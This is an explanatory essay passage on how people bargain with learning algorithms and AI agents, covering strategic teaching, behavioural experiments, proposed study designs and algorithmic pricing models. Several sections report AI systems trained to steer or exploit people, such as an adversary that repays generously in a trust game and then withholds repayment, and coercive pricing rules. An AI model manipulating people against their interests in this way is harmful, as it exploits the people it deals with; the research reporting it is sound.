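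A direct test could keep the groups of six and two, with AI agents as the six and people as the two. The researcher should start with a simple learning algorithm, because its update rate is easier to set than a language model's. The researcher would have to measure people's update rate in a separate experiment, where they face opponents with scripted demands.

With six agents and two people, the two sides should adapt equally fast when *a*/*h* is 3. The researcher could then compare agents that learn one, three, and nine times as much from each meeting as people do. If the extended model is right, and about half of each side starts by asking for 6, people should get the smaller share more often with the slowest agents and the larger share more often with the fastest. The researcher should also run sessions with four agents and four people, where the two sides should adapt equally fast when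 *a*/*h* is 1.

Other sessions should replace the six separate learners with one shared policy and vary how many past deals it uses. Adding 5 as a possible demand would show whether the effect persists when people can choose an even split. Only some participants should know that their opponents are AI agents, since knowing this might change how people bargain for reasons unrelated to learning.

The test would need more sessions than the original experiment. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the same size with a two-sided test would require about 33 sessions per condition, and more to compare conditions. But each session with six agents needs only two people, so 33 sessions would take 66 people, fewer than the 112 in the original.

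## Whether people or learning algorithms look further ahead

A fast learner may concede to a slower side if it responds only to present payoffs, but it may dominate if it plans for how the other side will learn. People can also plan ahead. For example, a salesperson might deliberately let several orders fail so that a buyer's agent learns to ask for less. Economists call this strategic teaching, which means giving up some payoff now to change what a learning opponent does later. Experiments have tested people both as teachers and as targets of trained systems that try to steer their behaviour.

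### People against five learning rules

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, had 681 people play a market game against a computer, most of them over the internet. The person and the computer each ran a firm and chose how much to sell in each of 40 rounds. The more they sold in total, the lower the price for both. As long as the price stayed above zero, a firm that sold *q* while its rival sold *r* earned

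(108 − *q* − *r*) · *q*

| Outcome | Person sells | Computer sells | Person's profit | Computer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both best-respond | 36 | 36 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Person leads, computer follows | 54 | 27 | 1,458 | 729 |
| Both hold back | 27 | 27 | 1,458 | 1,458 |

The leader in this game has to keep looking ahead. Once the computer sells 27, a person could earn 1,640 in the next round by selling 41 instead of 54, but the computer would then start to sell more. A 6–4 split is easier to maintain, because demanding 6 also earns the most immediately when the other side asks for 4.

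Participants knew they faced a computer with a fixed algorithm, but not which of five rules it followed. The table gives average quantities from the main internet version.

| Rule | How the computer chose its quantity | People sold | Computer sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best reply to the person's last quantity | 52 | 28 |
| Fictitious play | Best reply to all the person's past quantities | 46 | 32 |
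| Trial and error | Kept moving in one direction while profits rose, then turned back | 49 | 32 |
| Reinforcement learning | Favoured quantities that had earned well before | 47 | 36 |
| Imitation | Copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round | 46 | 48 |

People exploited every learning rule except imitation. About 15 per cent of first-time players sold at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds, which pushes a best-responding opponent into the follower's role. Against the best-response rule, this share was 19 per cent among first-time players and 32 per cent among people who played again.

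One person did even better than a leader by repeating a cycle of four quantities. The profits below are calculated from the payoff formula, without the random variation the researchers added to the computer's choices.

| Person sells | Computer sells | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

Flooding the market costs the person 108 and makes the computer sell nothing in the next round. The cycle earns an average of 1,520, only 2 less than the best possible cycle. The player's comments on two of the games were "tried to trick him" and "tricked him".

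To check whether people were looking ahead, Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player that was given the computer's next move in every round and chose the most profitable response for that round, ignoring the effect on later rounds. People who played more than once earned more than this simulated player when the computer used best response, reinforcement learning, or trial and error. They couldn't have predicted the computer's next move as accurately as the simulated player, so they must have gained by influencing later moves.

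The results are less impressive in absolute terms, since first-time players facing best response, fictitious play, and trial and error averaged slightly less than the 1,296 they would have earned if both sides had best-responded. They earned more than the computer but wasted some of the surplus. Luck also explains some of the highest scores. Nine of the ten best players faced reinforcement learning, and the top player won because the computer got stuck at very low quantities. Participants sold 42 units on average in the laboratory, where they earned money for their profits, and 49 on the internet.

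In the bargaining game, an agent that best-responds to the last demand would be very easy to teach. If both sides have been asking for 5, a person who asks for 6 loses one order worth 5, and the agent then asks for 4. The person gains 1 on each later order and breaks even on the sixth. In the experiment, fictitious play took longer to teach and earned more than any other rule, so a longer memory offers some protection. However, each participant played against their own computer opponent. One salesperson's foresight would achieve little against an agent that pools its records.

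### Why imitation resisted

Both firms receive the same price, so whichever sells more earns more as long as the price is above cost. Suppose the person tries to lead by selling 54 while the computer sells 36. The person earns 972 and the computer 648, so the computer copies the person and sells 54 too, and now neither earns anything. If the person then cuts back to 27, the computer earns 1,458 to the person's 729, so it keeps selling 54 and becomes the leader instead.

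This protection reduced both sides' profits over time, and people earned less than half of what they earned against best response, fictitious play, or trial and error. Even the best players didn't reach 1,296. *Imitation Dynamics in Cournot Games with Heterogenous Players* cites a later proof that this kind of imitation is unbeatable unless the game resembles rock-paper-scissors.

By the same reasoning, an imitating agent would also be hard to exploit in the 4–6 game. If it asks for 4 and the person gets 6, it copies the person and switches to 6. The next order then fails, but both sides earn nothing, so the agent has no better result to copy and keeps asking for 6. The person can only accept 4 or go without. Under replicator dynamics, by contrast, buyers copy successful buyers rather than their opponents, so they can learn to concede.

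### Trained systems that steer people

Dürsch and colleagues gave people opponents that could not plan, whereas Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan used a machine that could in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They trained a neural network on records of earlier participants to predict people's choices in a task. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to steer the people simulated by this network towards a goal over many rounds, and tested it on real people.

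In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which could hide a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall, but it could decide when to assign them. It placed rewards on the target square when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were likely to miss them. The 157 participants chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an even choice. *Attractor Inversion*, which analyses such steering with much smaller networks, traces the effect in this task to how people respond to choices that bring no reward.

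A ten-round trust game comes closer to bargaining. Each round, a person received 20 units and decided how much to invest. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much of it to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings made generous repayments at first, which encouraged people to invest, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that made random repayments. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version to equalise the two sides' earnings, and with 155 other people it narrowed the gap. A system's foresight can therefore make a division fairer or less fair, depending on its training goal.

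The adversary's training had ended before the game began, so its advantage did not come from learning faster during play. In a test of self-control, one version chose when to show the rare signal not to press a key, without seeing how people were responding. People made 11.7 errors on average instead of 9.5. The adversary needed an accurate model of people. When the researchers set the adversary trained on human choices against a standard learning algorithm, it got its target 55 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for an adversary trained on that algorithm.

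A company with records of its past negotiations might train a purchasing agent in the same way. This is an inference, and bargaining would be harder for the agent than the choice task, where the adversary controlled the rewards and had nothing at stake. Investors also had only ten rounds to notice that generous repayments were followed by meagre ones. Salespeople who saw this pattern in repeated negotiations might stop trusting early concessions.

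### People against programmed extortion

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) gave people more time. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against a program, without knowing that it was one. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, lists the payoffs as 30 cents each for mutual cooperation and 10 cents each for mutual defection. If only one side defected, it got 50 cents and the other got nothing.

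The strongly extortionate program never cooperated after the person had defected. If the person had cooperated, the program cooperated 69 per cent of the time when it had also cooperated and 54 per cent of the time when it had defected. This made cooperation worthwhile for the person but gave the program three times the person's share of any gain above 10 cents. A strongly generous program kept its expected earnings from exceeding the person's. In the table, the figures for constant cooperation come from these probabilities, and people's actual earnings per round come from their average total pay.

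| Cents per round | Program, if the person always cooperates | Person who always cooperates | Program in the experiment | People in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 37 | 19 | 19 | 13 |
| Strong generosity | 30 | 30 | 24 | 28 |

The extortionate program earned more than its human opponents but less than the generous program, because people refused to cooperate fully. Against the study's two extortionate programs, people cooperated in 30 per cent of the first ten rounds and 40 per cent of the last ten, a change that was not statistically significant. They did not give in at first and rebel later, despite the paper's title. Against the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 to 76 per cent.

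Hilbe and colleagues doubt that people simply had too little time to learn that cooperation earned them more, because people learned to cooperate with generous programs that were equally complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants also said that equality affected their decisions. When a person facing strong extortion cooperated 10 percentage points less often, the person lost about 1.1 cents per round and the program lost about 2.9.

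People may refuse in this way to teach an opponent to be fairer. But these programs couldn't learn, so the experiment can't show whether people were planning ahead or punishing unfairness for its own sake. Even a human opponent may not become fairer. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people who could win a €10 bonus for outcompeting others didn't become more cooperative when their partners withheld cooperation.

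Extortion doesn't always earn less than generosity, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people who tried to extort one another succeeded only when extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, cooperation broke down. In the bargaining game, a 6–4 split is an equilibrium, so an agent that insists on 6 may do better with people than the programs did in the prisoner's dilemma.

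### Algorithms that learn within a human-length game

The programs in these studies either lacked foresight or couldn't adapt. S++, the algorithm that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested in 2014, has some of both abilities. It chooses among a set of ready-made strategies, some of which lead and some of which follow. It also keeps an aspiration level, α, which is the payoff per round that it expects to be able to get, and considers only strategies that might reach it. After following a strategy for *m* rounds with an average payoff of *R*, it updates

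α ← λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)*R*

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. In the 4–6 game, S++ might begin with an aspiration of 6 and demand that much. If λ were 0.97 and every order failed, its aspiration would fall to 5 after six orders, and it would start to consider an even split. After 14, it would consider accepting 4. This illustration suggests that a stubborn person could teach S++ to concede, but that one who gives in early would teach it to keep demanding 6.

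Participants, nearly all of them graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, played four games of 50 to 57 rounds without knowing whether each partner was a person or a program. S++ did about as well with people as people did with one another, while an older learning algorithm did worse. S++ generally did better than people did when the partner was a copy of S++ or the older algorithm. The study did not measure how far ahead participants planned.

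*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared S++ with 24 other algorithms and found it among the best by every measure. In a game of chicken, S++ first tried to bully its partner. It taught one learning algorithm to accept this, but it switched to fair cooperation when paired with a copy of itself and learned to give way to a partner that always bullied. With people, S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, and people did no better with one another.

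The researchers then let players send messages from a fixed list before each round. In the final study, with 66 people, the messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation both between people and between people and the algorithm. Many people still broke off established cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoffs. The algorithm rarely did so. We can learn little about today's language-model agents from these older algorithms, but the findings about people are still relevant. People who can plan a four-round trick may also give up a profitable arrangement for a quick gain.

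### Experiments with newer agents

Garcia Segura and colleagues' learning-aware language model could impose its preferred convention in chicken even when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options. However, its opponents were other language models, which had no reason to resent an unequal split.

In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), each participant plays seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against either GPT-5.2 or another person. The model receives the earlier moves and the conversation so far. The four treatments vary the partner and how often the two sides can talk, but not how far ahead the model plans, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of foresight.

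Other recent work trains systems to interact with people, though not to bargain. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), a malicious agent harmed teams of people who had to decide how much influence to give each member's answers. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), by contrast, tested an algorithm designed to reach the best outcome for the person. The person and a machine running the algorithm jointly controlled the size of a circle that represented the person's cost. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) replaces the person being steered with a language model, using a two-choice task and a trust game like those that Dezfouli and colleagues used.

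### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would have people repeatedly divide 10 units with one of three randomly assigned agents, with each side asking for 4, 5 or 6. The first agent would best-respond to the person's recent demands. The second would be learning-aware, trained on a model of how people adjust their demands in this game. The third would always ask for 6. The two learning agents would update equally often, so that only their foresight differs, and all participants would receive the same description of their opponent.

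The agent that always asks for 6 is needed as a comparison because an agent can gain from firmness alone. If the learning-aware agent earns no more than this one, predicting how people learn has not helped it further. If people get 6 from the best-responding agent but only 4 from the learning-aware one, they can plan ahead, but the learning-aware agent plans better. If people can also hold the learning-aware agent to 5 or less, that would cast doubt on the view that it dominates.

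A researcher can recognise strategic teaching by comparing each person's demand with the one that would have earned the most in that round, given what the agent was likely to demand. A person who repeatedly accepts lower earnings, and stops once the agent has lowered its demand, is probably teaching it. Someone who keeps refusing to give in after many failures, with no sign that the agent will change, may care more about fairness.

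The game should last at least 200 rounds, and people should be able to play it again. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, pairs of competing people drove prices down almost to cost within 50 rounds. They began to sell less only after about 100 rounds, which a 60-round experiment would have missed, and came close to full collusion over a total of 1,200.

Finally, some participants should face an agent that learns from many people's orders. Each participant would bear the full loss from teaching it, while most of the benefit would go to others. If people teach a private agent but not a shared one, a company could keep their foresight from influencing its agent by pooling its records.

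## Whether people hold firm against AI counterparts

Slow learning protects people only if they don't lower their demands when facing a machine. If a seller opens with 4 instead of 6 because they know the buyer is an AI, slow learning keeps them at 4. In most recent experiments, people demanded at least as much from an AI as from a person, but one description of a machine made them more cautious.

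### What people offer a player labelled AI

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), the largest of these experiments, involved no AI. In it, 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and each group stayed together for ten rounds. Any two players could close a deal by holding the same split for ten seconds, with or without the third player's agreement. A point was worth £0.255 at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes.

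The screen labelled each opponent Human or AI, but every player was a person and nobody knew their own label. The design therefore isolates how people react to the label. In groups with both labels, "AI" players earned £0.725 per round on average, about 18 per cent less than the £0.879 that "Human" players earned.

| Group | "Human" players earned | "AI" players earned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "Human", one "AI" | £0.882 | £0.659 | £0.223 |
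| One "Human", two "AI" | £0.873 | £0.756 | £0.117 |

The gap was nearly twice as large when most players were "Human". But a lone "Human" between two "AI" players still earned more than they did.

"AI" players were part of the final deal in 83.5 per cent of rounds and "Human" players in 88.2 per cent. When they were part of it, they earned £0.873 and £0.996. The gap per round splits into two parts:

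worse terms: average inclusion × difference in earnings = 0.859 × £0.123 ≈ £0.106

being left out: average earnings × difference in inclusion = £0.935 × 0.047 ≈ £0.044

About 71 per cent of the gap therefore came from worse terms. Even when all three players agreed to a deal, the "AI" players got less.

People were tougher on "AI" opponents from their first offer. "Human" players who faced one opponent of each kind offered the "Human" 3.33 points and the "AI" 2.39. "AI" players, who didn't know their own label, made a similar distinction. But in completed two-player deals, people kept 5.37 points with an "AI" partner and 5.26 with a "Human" one, a difference that could be due to chance.

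In about half the groups, the instructions said the AI might be acting for another player. The gap was £0.148 in these groups and £0.160 in the others. There was little sign that representing a person helped, although a modest effect is still possible.

A real AI agent might respond to low offers differently from the people behind the "AI" labels. Also, nearly a third of the participants who joined a group dropped out or were missing from the analysis for other reasons, and the published counts don't show whether this happened more often with one label.

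### Offers and refusals with a real agent

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), laboratory participants bargained with either another person or a GPT-based agent. In each of ten rounds, two players divided 100 points by taking turns making offers, with at most three offers in total. Each rejection multiplied the value of the first player's eventual share by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4. If both cared only about their own points, the second player would accept an opening offer of 16, because they could not get more by rejecting it.

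People offered less to the agent than to other people. But as responders, they accepted unfair offers from the agent about as often as from a person.

People were more willing to accept the AI agent's unfair offers when its earnings might benefit another participant. AI purchasing agents bargain for companies, so a salesperson who thinks about the people behind the agent might also concede more easily. This is an inference, and a large company may not get as much sympathy as another participant in a laboratory.

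Other experiments had conflicting results on refusals. Fu and colleagues cite a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and co-authors in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from AI more often than comparable offers from people. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm mimicked people or optimised its own gains.

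### The description and the opponent

People may bargain differently with an AI because of what they have been told about it or because of how it behaves. *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) separated these two causes without deceiving anyone. Its 1,395 participants played 30 rounds of an auction for a prize of 100 points. Both bidders paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the prize.

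These rules encourage escalation. Suppose one player has bid 95 and the other 100. Stopping costs the lower bidder 95, whereas bidding 105 and winning costs only 5, so it can make sense to pay more than the prize is worth. The opponent then faces the same choice.

Participants faced another person, an AI trained to imitate people, or an AI trained to play optimally. The instructions named the opponent, gave an even chance between two kinds, or said less. Since the same opponent appeared under several true descriptions, Ferraz and Houf could estimate

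median price = 56.2 + effect of the actual opponent + effects of the opponents named

where 56.2 is the median closing price when people faced a person and had no information about their opponent.

| What changed | Effect on the median price |
|---|---|
| Instructions named a human as a possible opponent | +6.7 |
| Instructions named an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 |
| Instructions named "an AI" | −3.2, not distinguishable from zero |
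| Instructions named an AI trained to imitate people | +0.3, not distinguishable from zero |
| The opponent was actually either kind of AI | −9.3 |

The predicted median for someone who read that the opponent was an optimising AI and then faced it is 38.1 (56.2 − 8.8 − 9.3). This assumes that a description has the same effect whoever the opponent is. The experiment could test that assumption only in part, because some combinations of description and opponent would have required lying.

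In an exploratory analysis, people raised their own bid while already ahead less often when their counterpart was labelled an optimising machine. The typical participant did this 1.2 times per round in the reference condition, and the label lowered that number by 0.7. It had no detectable effect on how often people responded when they were behind, so they pushed less without giving in more readily.

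The lower prices against actual agents seem to have come mainly from the agents' bidding. People responded to the agents less often but raised more often while ahead, so their own contribution to the price hardly changed. This made sense because the agents never gave up when only one step behind.

Ferraz and Houf assigned descriptions to whole sessions rather than to individuals. All the sessions that mentioned an optimising machine took place over four days in March 2026, so other differences between sessions could explain part of the description's effect.

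### Why people can demand more and still hold back

Offering an AI less is compatible with bidding less against it because being tough has different consequences in the two games. In the three-player game, a low offer leaves more for the person who makes it but risks a refusal or a delay. In the auction, a bidder who is ahead at 60 earns 40 if the opponent stops. Raising to 65 reduces this to 35, so it helps only if it makes the opponent more likely to stop.

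People who care little about a machine's earnings have a reason to offer it less, but not to spend more to beat it. Expecting an optimising machine to be hard to intimidate is a reason to save the extra 5. Neither experiment shows that people reasoned this way, though Ferraz and Houf also suggest that people may see pushing such a machine as futile.

The studies also described the AI differently. Godazgar and colleagues told participants that the AI had been trained on human gameplay. The closest description in the auction study was of an AI trained to imitate people, and it had no detectable effect on bidding. The results therefore don't show that the same description had opposite effects.

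Both considerations could matter in the game with demands of 4 and 6, because asking for 6 takes more from the other side and risks losing the deal. Asking for 6 is the better choice only if the chance that the agent also asks for 6 is below one in three. If describing the agent as an optimiser raises a salesperson's estimate of that chance from one in four to one in two, the salesperson does better to ask for 4. A company might therefore get better opening terms just by describing its agent this way. The European Union's AI Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but, as Ferraz and Houf note, it leaves open how to describe the system.

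### Harder bargaining in a strategy game

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, observed people negotiating in words with AI opponents. In each of 82 games, one person and three language-model agents competed for territory on a map. They could make private deals but didn't have to keep them. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with an AI in the person's place. In the table, "average agent" means the average over six models.

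| | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops to an opponent, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |

People negotiated harder than most of the agents, although the difference between people and the average agent in accepting deals outright narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted offers much more readily than people did and won about as often, so tough negotiation wasn't necessary for success. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often people reached a deal, with 73.5 per cent in its introduction and 83.5 per cent in its results.

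A company could also make its agents tougher. When O'Neill and colleagues prompted agents to seek more favourable deals, the share they accepted outright fell from 68.5 to 51.5 per cent and their win rate rose from 22.2 to 30.9 per cent. The 40 human participants, all from one university, never played against other people, so the study can't show whether the participants bargained harder because their opponents were AI.

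### How little the experiments reveal about learning

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Players privately valued most colours differently from one another, so trades could benefit both sides. The researchers gave groups of language models the same starting positions, but people never traded with models.

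With three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the best possible joint gain and GPT-4o 62 per cent. But in the median accepted trade, people gave one chip for each chip they received, while GPT-4o gave 1.6. The models date from 2024, so the amounts they gave may be a poor guide to what current agents would give.

Each person played two games, and groups gained slightly more in the second, but the increase was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that people learn slowly, because two games leave little time to learn and chip values changed between them. The comparison also used each group's total gain, so it could miss a change in how the players divided that gain. Qian and colleagues consider it unclear whether people would keep to their fairness norms against machines.

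The auction suggests that people can adjust much faster to an unfamiliar opponent. In the first round, the median closing price was about 75 against an AI and 47 between two people. By the third or fourth round, prices against the AI had fallen below those between people and stayed there. The agents didn't learn, so people probably caused much of the change, although the agents' bids could also depend on the round. An experiment with only one round would have found only the higher prices against the AI.

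People showed no comparable sign of softening towards "AI" players in the three-player game. The overall earnings gap showed no clear trend over ten rounds. The extra points that "Human" players offered "Human" opponents grew from about 0.6 in the first round to 1.1 in the last, according to the fitted model. But in groups with two "AI" players, the earnings gap was smaller in the second half than over the whole session.

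Short sessions like these measure people's starting attitudes and early adjustments, not a settled convention. The players labeled "AI" didn't know their label, so they couldn't learn to expect less because of it, and the agents in the auction couldn't learn at all.

### What a longer study would track

A longitudinal study would follow the same salespeople and buyers' agents for many months. At one order a week, ten rounds would take ten weeks, just long enough for someone who remembers only their last ten orders to replace all of them once. The study should include agents that learn, agents that stay fixed, and human buyers for comparison, and it should randomly assign true descriptions to individual salespeople.

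The researchers should log every offer, outcome and outside option, and track which salespeople leave or switch to human buyers. If those who dislike bargaining with AI drop out, the remaining salespeople might look firmer even if none of them has become firmer.

Salespeople would need to be asked regularly what they expect the buyer to demand and whether they think it is an AI. Ferraz and Houf asked about the opponent's identity only after the last round, when 61 per cent of the people who had been told for certain that they faced a human guessed that they had faced an AI. Regular questions would also help distinguish a salesperson who refuses a bad offer out of principle from one who hopes to teach the agent to ask for less.

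After several months, the researchers could give some salespeople a different but equally true description of the same agent. If their demands changed immediately, the old terms probably depended on the description, whereas a convention would be more likely if the terms stayed the same. The researchers could also test whether new salespeople move towards the established terms even when their first demands are different.

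## Races for information and bargaining over terms

A salesperson who holds firm can do well against a faster agent because the agent gets nothing without the salesperson's agreement. In a race for information, the faster side doesn't need anyone's agreement. If a supplier forgets to update a price list after its costs rise, the first buyer to notice can order at the old price, and the supplier gains nothing by being slow to correct it. Speed can therefore be an advantage in one part of a business relationship and a disadvantage in another.

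### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Veller and colleagues model pure opposition with a matching game, in which one population does well when both populations choose the same option and the other does well when they choose different ones. The options are called left and right here, and each cell lists the matching side's payoff first.

| | Avoiding side chooses left | Avoiding side chooses right |
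|---|---|---|
| **Matching side chooses left** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Matching side chooses right** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose everyone starts on the left, so the matching side gets 1 and the avoiding side gets nothing. A member of the avoiding side who switches to the right earns 1, and the rest of that side follows. The matching side then earns nothing until it moves to the right too. The avoiding side moves back to the left, the matching side follows, and the cycle starts again. No cell is stable, so no convention can form.

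Some butterflies are in this position. A harmless species evolves to look like a poisonous one that predators avoid. The poisonous species then does better with a new pattern, and the harmless species evolves to copy that too.

At every point in the cycle, the side that is losing has a reason to change and the side that is winning doesn't. A faster side spends less time losing. Let *r* be how many times as often one population produces new variants, whether through shorter generations or more mutation. If the populations are otherwise equal and mutations are rare, the formula that Veller and colleagues derive implies

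time ahead ÷ time behind = (1 + φ*r*)/(*r* + φ), where φ = (1 + *w*)^(*N* − 1)

Here *N* is the size of each population and *w* is the strength of selection. With 50 members and a selection strength of 0.05, φ is about 10.9. A population three times as fast is then ahead about 71 per cent of the time, and one ten times as fast about 84 per cent of the time. Under very strong selection, the ratio approaches *r*, so a population three times as fast would be ahead three-quarters of the time.

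In the long run, stronger selection and a larger population help as well. Veller and colleagues found that every kind of speed except a higher mutation rate already helped over the first 50 generations.

The matching game differs most from bargaining in the effect of generation time, which had no long-run effect in the games with two conventions. The matching game has no convention to settle into, so speed remains an advantage. Populations of 50 also reach the long run about ten times sooner than in the games with conventions, after roughly 100 to 1,000 generations. When selection is strong, larger populations reach it even sooner, whereas in the games with conventions they take longer.

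### A race in a securities market

Securities traders race to act on news. Suppose a dealer offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01 each, and news arrives that makes them worth £10.05. Until the dealer withdraws the offer, any trader can buy the shares and gain £40 at the dealer's expense. If the dealer's cancellation reaches the exchange first, the dealer avoids this loss.

The size of the lead makes no difference. A trader whose order arrives a millionth of a second before the cancellation gets the full £40, and one whose order arrives just after it gets nothing. Both sides have a reason to pay for slightly faster equipment. If both buy it, each has spent money but wins only about as often as before.

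People who are not racing bear some of the cost, because dealers can recover their losses by widening the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. A dealer who loses one such race for every 20,000 shares of ordinary business has to earn an extra 0.2 pence on each of those shares to make up for the loss.

Slowness can't act as a commitment here because the dealer has already made a binding offer. The trader can accept it without persuading the dealer of anything or learning what else the dealer would accept. A dealer who is slow to raise a price of £10.01 therefore sells at that price, whereas a salesperson in the 4–6 game who is slow to lower a demand for 6 may eventually get it.

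### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Competing shops have partly opposed interests, since each would like to win the other's customers by charging a little less, but both earn more when prices are high. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied how speed affects this competition. They collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019, and labelled the retailers anonymously as A to E.

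| Retailer | When it could change prices | Average price for the same product, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – |
| B | Within the hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | Once a day | 9.6% higher |
| D | Once a week | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week | 33% higher |

The fast retailers seemed to react to the slow ones. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product about 0.8 more times than it otherwise would have (a 13 per cent increase), and B about 0.3 more times (34 per cent).

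To explain why faster retailers charge less, Brown and MacKay use a model in which a slow firm sets its price once per period and a fast firm can change its price during the period. In their two-firm example, costs are zero and each firm sells

1 − own price + other firm's price

If the slow firm charges *p*, the fast firm earns the most by charging (1 + *p*)/2. When the fast firm can react immediately, the slow firm knows that this is the price it will face, so it earns

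*p* · [1 − *p* + (1 + *p*)/2] = *p*(3 − *p*)/2

This is highest when *p* is 1.5. The table compares that outcome with slower reactions.

| When the fast firm can react | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, because both set prices together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halfway through the period | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
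| Immediately | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

The slow firm leads and the fast firm follows, as with the frequently retrained spam filter. Both firms gain at their customers' expense. The follower gains more than the leader, unlike in the 4–6 game, where the follower gets the smaller share.

The difference comes from the leader's incentives. In the 4–6 game, the leader takes a tough position and the follower's best reply is to give way. In the pricing game, the leader does best by raising its price, because it knows the follower will then charge more too. The higher price also leads some of the leader's customers to switch to the follower.

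Firms in this model prefer to differ in speed. If both are slow, one would give up as much as 21 per cent of its profit to react halfway through the period. If both are fast, they compete as hard as two slow firms, and one would pay up to 8 per cent of its profit to become slower, even though its rival would gain more from the change.

Brown and MacKay then fitted a model of all five retailers to the observed prices and simulated what would happen if the retailers set prices simultaneously. They estimated that the differences in speed raised average prices by 5.2 per cent and total profits by 9.6 per cent, and reduced consumers' gains from buying by 4.1 per cent. The estimated increase in profits was 22 per cent for A, the fastest retailer, and about 4 per cent for each of the weekly retailers.

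These effects are much less certain than the differences in timing. Brown and MacKay couldn't observe how much each retailer sold, so they estimated market shares from Google searches. The weekly retailers might also charge more because their customers are less sensitive to price. Differences in shipping and distribution costs didn't appear to explain much of the price gap.

### A faster firm that commits to a rule

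The fast firm in that model picks its best price each time it can. A later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), lets the firm also commit to a pricing rule that stays in force over many periods. For instance, a company might have software that checks a rival's prices every 15 minutes but reprogram it only once a month.

They treat speed and commitment as separate abilities. In this example, speed means reacting instantly, and commitment means that the firm never departs from its rule and values future profits almost as much as present ones. The rival maximises its current-period profit and understands how the rule will react. Each firm sells 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × the other firm's price, again at no cost.

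| What the algorithmic firm has | Its price | Rival's price | Its profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only, so it leads | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only, so it follows | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

With both abilities, the algorithmic firm programs this rule:

charge 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15; otherwise charge (2 + rival's price)/3

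The second part is the firm's most profitable reply to any other price. If the rival departs from 2.15, its best price is 1.14. The algorithm then cuts the firm's price to 1.05 before the rival can react, and the rival earns 0.76. The rival earns the same by charging 2.15, so it gains nothing by departing. Brown and MacKay call this outcome coercive.

A slow firm couldn't make the threat work, because the rival would profit from undercutting it for the rest of the period. A fast firm without commitment couldn't make it work either, because once the rival charged 2.15, the fast firm could cut its own price from 1.93 to 1.38 and raise its profit from 1.21 to about 1.44. The rival would expect this and wouldn't charge 2.15.

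If the two firms formed a cartel, each would charge 2 and earn 1. The coercing firm earns more than 1, but the two firms together earn slightly less than they would in a cartel, and customers are worse off. With full commitment, the coercing firm can earn more than its cartel share without being infinitely fast, as long as its reaction is in force for more than about half of each period. If its reaction is in force for less than about 40 per cent of the period, the rival earns more than the coercing firm.

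The result doesn't require the rival to understand the rule. Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that sees only its own prices and profits, and keeps moving its price in whichever direction increases its profit. The algorithmic firm uses a simpler rule, always charging a fixed fraction of the rival's price. Their formulas imply a fraction of 12/13, or about 92 per cent, for an instant reaction.

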